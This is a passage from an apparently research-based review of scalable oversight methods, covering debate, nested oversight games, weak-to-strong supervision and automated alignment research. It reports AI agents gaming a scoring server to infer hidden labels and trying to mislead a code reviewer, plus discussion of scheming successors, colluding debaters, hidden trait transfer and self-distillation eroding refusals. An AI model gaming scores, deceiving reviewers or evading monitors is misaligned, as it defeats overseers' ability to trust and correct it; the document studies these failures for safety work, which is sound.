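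for some fairly small number ρ. For example, suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which makes ρ equal to 4. A long mathematical proof is much less stable, since one false step can ruin it. The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't tell them apart from obfuscated ones. An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three new co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

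Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that training of this kind rewards a model for answering nearly all questions correctly, but not that the judge reaches the right verdict in every debate. That gap is serious for the problem Yudkowsky describes, where a single wrong answer about whether a system would seize power could lead to everyone's death.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out four things a developer would need to show about an AI system doing research inside a company: the system has become good at debating, being good at debating makes it mostly honest, it stays honest while in use, and the setting tolerates some errors. A company can recover from a few false research results, but it is much harder to think of a setting that could tolerate a misaligned superintelligence's errors.

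### Questioning a single model

Debate assumes that its two sides are equally able and that one of them is truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a weak verifier can sometimes do without the second model. Earlier work had proved this impossible for some calculations that depend on human answers, because the result might depend on every answer being right and the verifier would have to check them all. The paper avoids this problem by requiring the result to stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers is wrong, so the verifier can check a random sample. The number of checks grows in proportion to 1/ε, so a result that holds with up to 1% of the answers wrong needs about ten times as many checks as one that holds with up to 10% wrong.

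These proofs assume that the verifier is a program that never makes a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replace it with a person who sometimes does. In their example, a conference organiser wants to know whether an AI system's schedule has any conflicts. If there are J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails the check with probability at least 1/J. More checks make the organiser less likely to accept a bad schedule, but more likely to reject a good one by mistake. Zhang and colleagues work out how many checks keep both risks acceptable.

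When a schedule has a thousand requirements and one conflict, a single random check misses the conflict 999 times out of 1,000. Random checks work well only if a false conclusion has to be wrong in many places, which is roughly what stability means in a debate. Some claims about a superintelligence may meet this condition, but the claim that it is safe probably doesn't, because one hidden tendency that appears only in rare circumstances would make that claim false.

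### How often the overseer wins

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and a usually stronger system, the Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model has a separate rating for each role. The ratings work like the Elo ratings of chess players, so the overseer's chance of winning is

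p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H is its opponent's. With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

A model's rating in a game depends on its general ability, g. Engels and colleagues assume that the relationship has a flat part at each end:

E(g) = E₁ if g ≤ g₁
E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂
E(g) = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

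Below g₁, a player is too weak for a little more ability to help, like a toddler at chess. Above g₂, more ability stops helping, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. In between, each point of general ability adds α points of skill. Engels and colleagues first tested this on a simple counting game, measuring each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The models' results roughly followed the predicted curve.

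The upper plateau matters a great deal for superintelligence. If extra ability eventually stopped helping the system under review in some oversight task, people would only need an overseer good enough for that task, however capable the system became.

Engels and colleagues then had up to 14 models play four games that resemble oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly their enemy. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects programs for hidden flaws. In Wargames, a role-played story about a company, the overseer tries to stop an AI system from escaping.

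| Game | Whom general ability helps | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides, but the overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | The judge, but hardly the debaters | 51.7%, where guessing gives about 50% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides, but the overseer less | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The overseer, but hardly the opponent | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but that rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. A more hopeful result is that more capable models were better judges in Debate but hardly more persuasive debaters. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at writing flawed programs that worked, but the flaws in those working programs were no more likely to escape notice.

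### A worked example

The percentages in the table already assume a chain of overseers, with whatever number of steps works best. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step:

P(n) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Adding steps makes each one easier but also creates more opportunities to fail. To see which effect wins, suppose that one point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. Let G be the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, and D the difference between them in skill at the game. With n equal steps, the overseer is D − G + G/n points behind at each step, and

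P(n) = (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n)

D − G is how far the overseer would be behind an opponent of equal general ability. If D is 400 and G is 800, D − G is −400, so the task puts the overseer 400 points ahead. If D and G are both 800, the two sides are even.

| Number of steps | G = 800, D = 400 | G = 800, D = 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 31.9% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0.3% |
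| 5 | 32.6% | 0.2% |

With the head start, an overseer covering the whole gap at once is 400 points behind. Splitting the gap into two steps makes each contest even. With four steps, the overseer is 200 points ahead in each contest and has a 76% chance of winning it. Adding a fifth step slightly lowers its chance of winning them all. Without the head start, the overseer is behind at every step, however small, so each extra step adds another contest it will probably lose. A chain therefore helps only if the task favours the overseer when both sides are equally able.

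Even a well-designed chain is less likely to succeed as it gets longer. If the head start stays at 400 points but the gap G doubles to 1,600, the best plan has eight steps and succeeds 11% of the time, which is the square of the earlier 33%. Doubling the gap again would square the probability again, to about 1%. Nobody knows how many points separate present models from a superintelligence, but on these assumptions a long chain would need a head start much larger than 400 points to be worth relying on.

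These numbers shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The weakest and strongest models that Engels and colleagues tested were only 274 points apart, so even the 400-point results are extrapolations. They tested single steps and calculated the results for chains. They also prompted their models to deceive, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might do it better or more patiently.

The formula also treats the steps as independent. A misaligned model that passed its own check would become the overseer at the next step and could let its successor through on purpose. But a later check might also reveal an earlier mistake in time to correct it. Engels and colleagues point out that their model leaves out such connections, which could make a real chain either better or worse than the product suggests.

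They add that people might have to repeat the whole process with every new generation of superhuman systems. If each round had a 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control would fall below half after seven rounds.

### What overseers manage in practice

People are the first link in any of these methods, and recent experiments suggest that they are a weak one. In the first of two studies, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to answer difficult two-choice questions with the help of GPT-4, which was right about 75% of the time. Some first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers, a simpler procedure similar to debate. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall.

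Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a more optimistic experiment from 2022, in which people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who continued the conversation past one exchange were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That works only when people know things the model doesn't, which is becoming less common.

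Having two sides does seem to help. In experiments from 2024 that Recchia and colleagues review, judges became more likely to agree with a single AI adviser as it got stronger, even though it argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate avoids some of this by also letting the judge hear an equally strong opponent. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that relying on a human judge undermines the method.

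Experiments in which AI systems do the overseeing have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about very hard exam questions. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. When the other model deliberately defended wrong answers, the questioner rejected most of them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, used several weaker overseers to restrain a stronger agent and kept its rate of violations close to a chosen limit, but their method needs a safe action for the agent to fall back on.

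### Which methods need a chain

Nested oversight needs a chain of models by definition, and so does recursive reward modelling if the agents are trained one after another. Amplification also needs a chain, but the models in it can all be successive versions from one training run. Debate doesn't need a chain, only a judge, who can be a person, and a second copy of the system under review. Single-model proofs need only a verifier and a claim of the right kind.

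None of these methods requires anyone to release a model, so a company as secretive as SSI could use any of them. But a chain does require people to have good reason to trust each model before they rely on it. Wide public use can provide that reason, as in Anthropic's continuity argument. A secretive developer would have to make up for the lack of public use with more testing of its own.

If ability jumped straight from today's models to superintelligence, the main methods left would be debate and weak-to-strong supervision, which assumes that some of the overseer's labels will be wrong. Unlike a chain of trusted models, debate would then depend on two copies of the same system competing with each other. Zero-sum scoring is supposed to make each copy expose the other's lies, but copies of a misaligned system would have the same aims, and might care more about those than about winning. Engels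 and colleagues warn that advanced debaters could work together to deceive the judge. An older, weaker model is less likely to take part in such collusion, but it is also less likely to notice it.

For that reason, an intermediate model would be useful in a debate, though the method doesn't strictly need one. It could help the human judge follow the arguments and watch for signs that the two sides were cooperating. A model closer in ability to the debaters would detect more, but it would be harder for people to know whether they could trust it.

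## Can a weak supervisor align a much stronger model in one step?

Like debate, weak-to-strong supervision would still be possible after a jump from today's models to superintelligence. The hope is that the strong model learns what its supervisor meant to teach without learning the mistakes in the supervisor's labels. If this worked across a wide enough capability gap, a direct project could use people or today's models to supervise a superintelligence, without intermediate models.

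Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, including Leike and Sutskever, ran the first large test of the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They reasoned that a strong model has already learned a great deal before anyone supervises it. If it can write complicated code, for example, it probably also knows enough to tell whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to get the model to use what it already knows.

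### The performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues put a small model in the place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained one copy of a large model on those labels and another copy on correct labels, to find the best result they could expect, which they call the ceiling. The performance gap recovered compares the three scores:

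PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one of the smaller experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, which classified 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. A much better image model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9%, its ceiling, when trained on correct ones. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between supervisor and ceiling, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.42. A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better student. A less capable model got only 60.7% right with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was 0.58 because its ceiling was just 63.7%.

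A developer also needs correct labels to calculate PGR, both to score the student and to train the model that sets the ceiling. Nobody will have such labels for the most important questions about a superintelligence. A direct project could measure PGR on practice tasks, but it would have to assume that the result carried over to those questions.

### Three tasks, three different results

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 sets of language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense, on chess puzzles, and on a reward model's task of predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred.

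| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of a wider gap | Chain compared with one direct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Larger students recovered more, but weaker supervisors lowered the score | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 across small gaps | Larger students recovered less | Clear improvement, especially for larger students |
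| Preferences between answers | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Poor even across fairly small gaps | No improvement |

Students beat their supervisors on almost every task, which is surprising because they were trained only to copy them. However, the results are worst for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to alignment. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

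They had some success with simple remedies. On the language questions, they rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even when the supervisor disagreed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, though it slightly hurt smaller students. On preferences, they first trained the student on the conversations without saying which answers people had liked, which added 0.1 to 0.2. No remedy worked on every task. (Anthropic's automated researchers have since raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 in one project.)

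Burns and colleagues compared direct training with a chain in which a weak model taught a somewhat larger one, which then labelled examples for a still larger one, with two intermediate models before the final student. In chess, students taught directly by a weak model stopped improving as they got larger, but students at the end of a chain kept improving. Burns and colleagues attribute this to PGR in chess falling as the gap between teacher and student widens, which makes several small steps work better than one large one. On the other two tasks, PGR was about the same or higher across wide gaps, so they saw less to gain from a chain. They ran only preliminary experiments on those tasks.

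"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" adopts the Superalignment plan and proposes using weak-to-strong supervision to align the plan's first automated researcher, not to align a superintelligence in one step. The paper predicts that this researcher will already be superhuman in some important ways.

### Why the real problem may be harder

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiments were probably too easy. One is that the strong models had learned from text people wrote, which already contained human judgements on many of the test questions or similar ones. The weak labels therefore only had to bring out abilities that people had shown in that text. No text shows how a superhuman judge would answer, so a superintelligence's knowledge may be harder to draw out. The AlexNet experiment partly answers this worry, because its students had learned from images without any labels and still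 recovered about half of the gap. But people sort photographs easily, and the students only had to label differences they could already detect.

The other worry is that the student will copy its supervisor's mistakes. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of them than smaller ones did, apparently because one model's errors are hard for another to predict. A superintelligence would probably be very good at predicting what people will say, so it could learn to give the answer a person would give, much like the wrong reporter in ARC's diamond story. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by writing the supervisor's answer into each question, so the student could copy it effortlessly. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the reward for confidence, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046.

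This is the more serious problem for a direct project. Larger students tend to copy less, but this may hold only while copying is difficult. A jump to superintelligence could take the project past the point where copying becomes easy, with no intermediate student to show that the trend had reversed.

### When a student can surpass its teacher

Theorists have since worked out why a student doesn't always copy its teacher's mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a simple formula for one type of linear student, meaning roughly a student that can only add up a fixed set of patterns. Divide the teacher's squared error into a part a that the student is able to reproduce and a part b that it isn't. Let c be the error that the student would make even with correct labels. Then

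teacher's error = a + b
student's error = a + c

The student outperforms its teacher whenever b is larger than c. Making the student more capable shrinks c, which helps, but a more capable student can also reproduce more of its teacher's mistakes, which shrinks b. On this account alone, a student able to represent everything its teacher believes would gain nothing.

Such a student can still do better if its developer stops training early. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyse a simplified network so large that it reproduces its teacher exactly if trained for long enough. Earlier in training, it has learned the main pattern but few of the teacher's mistakes. Even with perfect timing, its error can't fall below the square of the teacher's error, on a scale where 1 is the error of a model that has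 learned nothing. A teacher with an error of 0.1 might therefore produce a student with an error of 0.01, but a teacher with an error of 0.9 can't produce one better than 0.81. This limit applies to a teacher whose only weakness is its small size. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a related model and found that a student can improve with more data at the best possible rate even when its teacher doesn't improve at all.

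Nobody can tell exactly when to stop training without correct answers. In Burns and colleagues' experiments with wide gaps, students often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.15 to PGR on the language questions, but finding that moment required checking the students against the correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) derives the same rise and fall mathematically for a small image-recognition network with plenty of data.

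A developer cannot always tell from the student's behaviour whether the training helped. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) ties the student's gain to how far it disagrees with its teacher, which anyone can measure. But Li and Cai construct two situations in which the teacher, the student and all the unlabelled data are identical and only the true answers differ. The student's squared error is 3 lower than its teacher's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. A modest number of correct labels would show which situation a developer is in, but for a superintelligence, people could supply such labels only for questions they can answer themselves.

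In experiments, the student also sometimes ends up worse than its supervisor. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that this often happens when the data in use differs in kind from the training data. Their remedy, which learns how much to rely on each of several weak models, did over 30% better than the alternatives on unfamiliar data. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports another failure on maths problems, where a supervisor that gave only answers got 14.6% right and its student 13.6%, compared with 74.8% and 75.2% when the supervisor wrote out its reasoning. A direct project would face both difficulties, because it would have to train on questions people can judge and then handle questions they can't, and people often can't explain their judgements step by step.

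### Chains against direct steps since 2023

Two 2026 studies repeated the comparison of a chain with a direct step using Alibaba's open Qwen models and got opposite results. In both, the smallest model had 0.5 or 0.6 billion weights and the final student had 14 billion.

| Task and method | Direct step | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles, random selection of labels | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Chess puzzles, most trusted labels only | 44.1% | 48.2% |
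| Maths, standard method | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| Maths, variant method | 79.9% | 79.4% |

The chess results are from *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026). The researchers trained a small network to read the supervisor's internal activity as it answered and predict whether the answer was right, then kept only the labels it rated highest. About 95% of these were correct. The final student did better than one trained on the same number of correct labels, which scored 40.0%. The researchers attribute the filter's success mainly to which puzzles it selected, though its preference for easier puzzles doesn't explain the gain for large students. Some moves that the dataset marks as wrong were actually stronger, which also helped a little. For the final student, filtering the labels added more than chaining the models did. But the filter needs correct labels to learn from, and it works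 less well when the type of task changes.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the maths experiments in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*. The student wrote its own solutions, and the teacher scored each word by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Every student outperformed its weaker teacher, but all eight chains did slightly worse than a direct step from the smallest model. The differences ranged from half a point to just under three points. The researchers did each run only once, so the consistent direction of the differences is more convincing than their size.

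This is surprising, because a chain should do better than a single step. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, an intermediate model could reach 70%, and a final model could reach 80%. Suppose also that each step recovers half the gap between the supervisor's score and the score the student could reach. If the original supervisor trains the final model directly, the final model reaches 70%. In a chain, the intermediate model reaches 65% and then supervises the final model, which reaches 72.5%, halfway between 65% and 80%.

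In Bao and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model scored 39.8% after training on correct answers. The same training brought the middle model (1.5 billion weights) to 63.6% and the largest (3 billion) to 73.6%, which can serve as ceilings. When the smallest model taught the largest directly, the largest scored 61.4%, a PGR of 0.64. In the chain, the smallest model taught the middle one, which scored 53.0%, a PGR of 0.55. The middle model then taught the largest, which reached only 60.4%, a PGR of 0.36 for that step. The middle model was a worse teacher than the smallest, despite being far more accurate. Bao and colleagues suggest that a more accurate teacher helps only if it has something new to offer, and that each step may pass on less of what the original expert had learned.

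Skipping the intermediate models lowered accuracy by at most about four points in these experiments, and did not lower it at all in maths. This is encouraging for a direct project, but the final student was less than thirty times the size of the first teacher, and all the tasks had right answers that someone could check.

### Mistakes where the supervisor can't see them

Average accuracy doesn't show where the remaining mistakes are. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for them in students that had two goals. A weak model taught the student to prefer harmless answers, while a second source of training pulled the other way, either by rewarding harmful choices directly or by teaching it to be helpful. They then took the cases that the student got wrong only because of the second goal, and calculated

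deception score = mistakes on cases that the student knows and the supervisor doesn't / all such mistakes

A model counted as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it chose the right answer with at least 75% confidence.

In the first experiments, nearly all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some passed 0.5 when the supervisor was GPT-2, the smallest model. The score rose as the student got stronger or the supervisor got weaker. Giving the student only correct, confident labels didn't help. Putting an intermediate model between the supervisor and the student lowered the score, but much of the problem remained.

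"Deception" may be too strong a word here. A weak supervisor's labels are least reliable where it doesn't know the answer, so they would do the least to correct a competing goal there, even if the student had no tendency to deceive. Stronger students also know more cases that the supervisor doesn't, so there are more chances for such mistakes. Yang and colleagues reply that the score grew faster than the number of those cases. They also found a similar pattern in students with no second goal, but accept that they can't tell deception from the effect of the supervisor's unreliable labels. Whatever the cause, the mistakes are concentrated where the supervisor is least able to notice them, and a wider gap between supervisor and student makes this worse. This is better evidence for intermediate models than any of the accuracy results, because an intermediate model knows some of the cases that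 the first supervisor would miss.

### Faults that pass from model to model

An intermediate model can also pass on its own faults. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues reported that models can pass on traits to other models with the same base through data unrelated to those traits. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a model that it loves cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, and removed anything that wasn't a three-digit number. A second copy of the original model, trained on 10,000 of these lists, then often named cats as its favourite animal.

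If this happened with dangerous traits, inspecting the training data would not reveal it. But Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common way to save computing power, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a model trained on numbers generated by a model that preferred wolves named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%, when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% with no instructions. They couldn't check OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

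Models can also share mistakes because they learned from similar data, even when none passes them to another. In *Great Models Think Alike* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that a student gains more from a supervisor whose knowledge complements its own, regardless of the supervisor's accuracy. They also warn that capable models' mistakes are becoming more alike. A chain of models from one company may therefore add less independent checking than its length suggests.

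The most striking fault appears when a model teaches itself. In self-distillation, a model answers a question with extra information in its prompt, and the developer trains the same model to answer that way without the information. The trained model then teaches the next round. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, 2026) did this with 20 harmful requests that their models had answered safely or refused. The only extra information was a harmless remark, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". They then tested the models on 440 other harmful requests.

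When the remark was "Excellent", Qwen3 complied with 97% of these requests, up from 31%, and Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 94%, up from 26%. A remark telling the models not to help had no such effect. When a simulated user praised Qwen3's refusals instead, compliance still rose to as much as 64%. Harmless training questions chosen at random did no damage, but questions selected with a search method raised Qwen3's compliance to 83%. The models did not get worse at maths, so a developer who tested only for ability would not have noticed the change. Larger models were affected more.

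These figures are from the training round in which each model behaved worst, and few developers would train repeatedly on the same 20 harmful requests. A model that complies with 97% of harmful requests would also fail any ordinary safety test. A slower drift in something that developers don't test would be more dangerous, but nobody has shown that self-distillation causes one.

### What a direct project would avoid

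A direct project would avoid only some of these faults. Hidden traits would probably not pass from today's models to a superintelligence built on a new design, such as the one SSI hopes for, because the two would not share a base model. But traits might pass between versions of one model if the project kept training new versions on the outputs of older ones. Self-distillation involves no separate predecessor, so a project that released nothing could run into progressive misalignment as easily as any other. If the project trained only one system, it would have no earlier version to compare that system's refusals with.

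One-step alignment could avoid the shared mistakes of AI supervisors by taking all its labels from people. But a superintelligence trained on human text would copy human mistakes more easily than any others, and relying only on people would make the gap between supervisor and student as wide as possible. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the share of mistakes that the supervisor couldn't see was largest when this gap was widest.

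## Does automated alignment research need a trusted predecessor?

If people can't label a superintelligence's work well enough, a project could ask AI to invent a better way of aligning it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute describe a typical plan for this in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Call the present system Agent N and its successor Agent N+1. Many copies of Agent N work with people on ways to align Agent N+1, and together they estimate

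P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

where scheming means secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the probability is high enough, the developer puts Agent N+1 to work on the same problem for Agent N+2. People do a smaller share of the research each time.

The series has to start with an Agent 0 that people have checked for themselves. Each agent supplies the evidence about the next, so a scheming Agent 0 could corrupt everything after it. The plan also depends on small gaps in ability between agents, because each one has to be able to align the next.

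### Why people would build a researcher first

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith says developers should aim for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a system that would safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He compares this with a path on which humans work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves. He argues that an alignment MVP is no harder to align than a superintelligence, so people who could align a superintelligence alone could also align the MVP, and would then have its help. If they couldn't align a superintelligence alone, the MVP might be their only way to do it.

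A direct project would be on the humans-only path only if it had no suitable model of its own and couldn't borrow one. Carlsmith thinks any AI capable of taking control from people would also be capable of expert-level alignment research, so somebody will probably have such a model for at least a while before an AI takes control. A jump straight from today's models to superintelligence would skip that stage.

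The Institute's plan also draws on a 2025 proposal by Joshua Clymer, who thinks that human safety researchers should aim to replace themselves instead of trying to align a superintelligence directly. He thinks they should hand over the work only when an AI is more capable than they are at everything it requires, and more trustworthy, meaning that the AI will go on behaving as well as it did in tests. A developer could test capability by, for example, removing two years of safety research from a model's training data and seeing whether the model rediscovers the results. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, because a model that behaves well in every test may only be pretending.

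### Why a superintelligence can't take its place

A superintelligence would easily meet Clymer's condition on capability, so a direct project might ask it to solve its own alignment. People would then have to decide whether to believe the answer. Carlsmith points out that we judge a piece of work partly by examining it and partly by what we know about its source. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story, but a superintelligence could easily invent one.

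People reading a superintelligence's research on its own alignment couldn't rely on the quality of the work, so they would have to know whether the system was trying to help them. But knowing that would already give them most of what they wanted from the research.

Mathematics is a partial exception, because people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. A superintelligence could prove a theorem about some safer design, and a computer could confirm the proof. But somebody would still have to judge whether the theorem's assumptions hold for a real system and whether its conclusion amounts to safety. Carlsmith considers getting useful research out of scheming AI systems, but he calls this "quite scary" even when the research is only as good as an expert's.

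An intermediate model avoids the circularity because people can check its work against that of human experts and can probably survive its mistakes.

### Nine agents and one score

AI systems can already do some alignment research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in weak-to-strong supervision. A very small model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, guessed which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and the agents had to use its guesses to train a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Each agent had its own workspace, and they all shared a forum and a store of code. The agents never received the correct labels, but when one submitted predictions, a server returned the performance gap recovered (PGR).

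Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. They did best when each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without these suggestions they soon converged on a few similar ideas, though according to Anthropic they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. A fixed research procedure made their results worse because it kept them from running a small test before committing to a more intensive one.

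For example, one method the agents found, which had a PGR of 0.78, first prompts the untrained student to judge each pair of answers, with the question worded in several ways. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, such as those where the teacher has low confidence or the student disagrees with it. It uses these estimates to calculate a probability for each label, and trains the student on the probabilities. The student judges better after training, so the method uses its new judgments to improve the estimates and trains again. Wen and colleagues could understand all of the agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

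The ideas did not always work on new subjects. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on maths and code, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 at judging maths answers and 0.47 at judging code, which was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made results on code worse, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were poor for code. They also trained Claude Sonnet 4 with the method that had earlier scored 0.78, using Anthropic's production training system. The result improved by half a point, which was within the noise. They tried only one idea and suspect that they asked Sonnet 4 for its opinions too crudely. The result is therefore weak evidence that the agents' methods fail on large models, but it gives no reason to think that they work there.

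The agents also looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some ignored the teacher and relied on the most common answer to a maths question, which was usually right. Others ran the code they were supposed to be judging, kept whichever of many similar runs scored best by chance, or used the scoring server to work out some of the hidden labels. The researchers disqualified these results. They had predicted none of the tricks, and the agents found new ones when the researchers tried to block them.

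Claude Opus 4.6 was therefore a very good researcher, but nobody should have trusted it. The experiment still worked because the researchers held the correct labels and could test each method on fresh data. When people have a check like that, they need a capable predecessor but don't need to trust it.

### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, moved from supervision to misbehaviour itself. They gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one kind of misbehaviour at a time to reduce in a small open model. An agent would read the literature, write up a training method and spend about 30 minutes applying it on a single processor. It then saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score came from three to five public tests, each of which measured how much of the possible improvement the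 method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A perfect score is 1. Chen and colleagues combined the test results with a geometric mean, which is 0 if even one test shows no improvement. An agent that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third test would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.6.

| Misbehaviour | What the tests penalise | Gap closed |
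|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a flawed measure of the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Saying under pressure what the model knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request disguised by a trick | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the answer | 60% |
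| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it doesn't belong | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source provided does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | 26% |

Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code for every method and rejected any that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also discarded methods that made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. On another test the agents never saw, the best methods improved on the untrained model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the gains carried over to larger models. In a separate week-long experiment, agents reduced all ten at once in a model with 72 billion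 weights.

For comparison, the researchers recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so expert guidance may already add little on problems where results can be scored.

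The agents mostly refined published methods. On sycophancy, where they made the least progress, 98% of their methods were versions of one known technique. Cheating was rare, and in two thirds of the cases an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. In eight cases, however, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. The monitor caught these attempts partly because the agents had written down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models might not do this.

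One experiment came close to the Institute's plan, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, and its best attempt, which used about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full alignment training closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise this score, while Anthropic's training presumably had many other aims. The two models were also very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks. A direct project would attempt the same thing with a far larger difference in ability.

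### Research that nobody can score

Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. Some research only has to raise a score, as the agents did with PGR. In ordinary science, people have to interpret their results, but experiments expose many of their mistakes. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they often still disagree.

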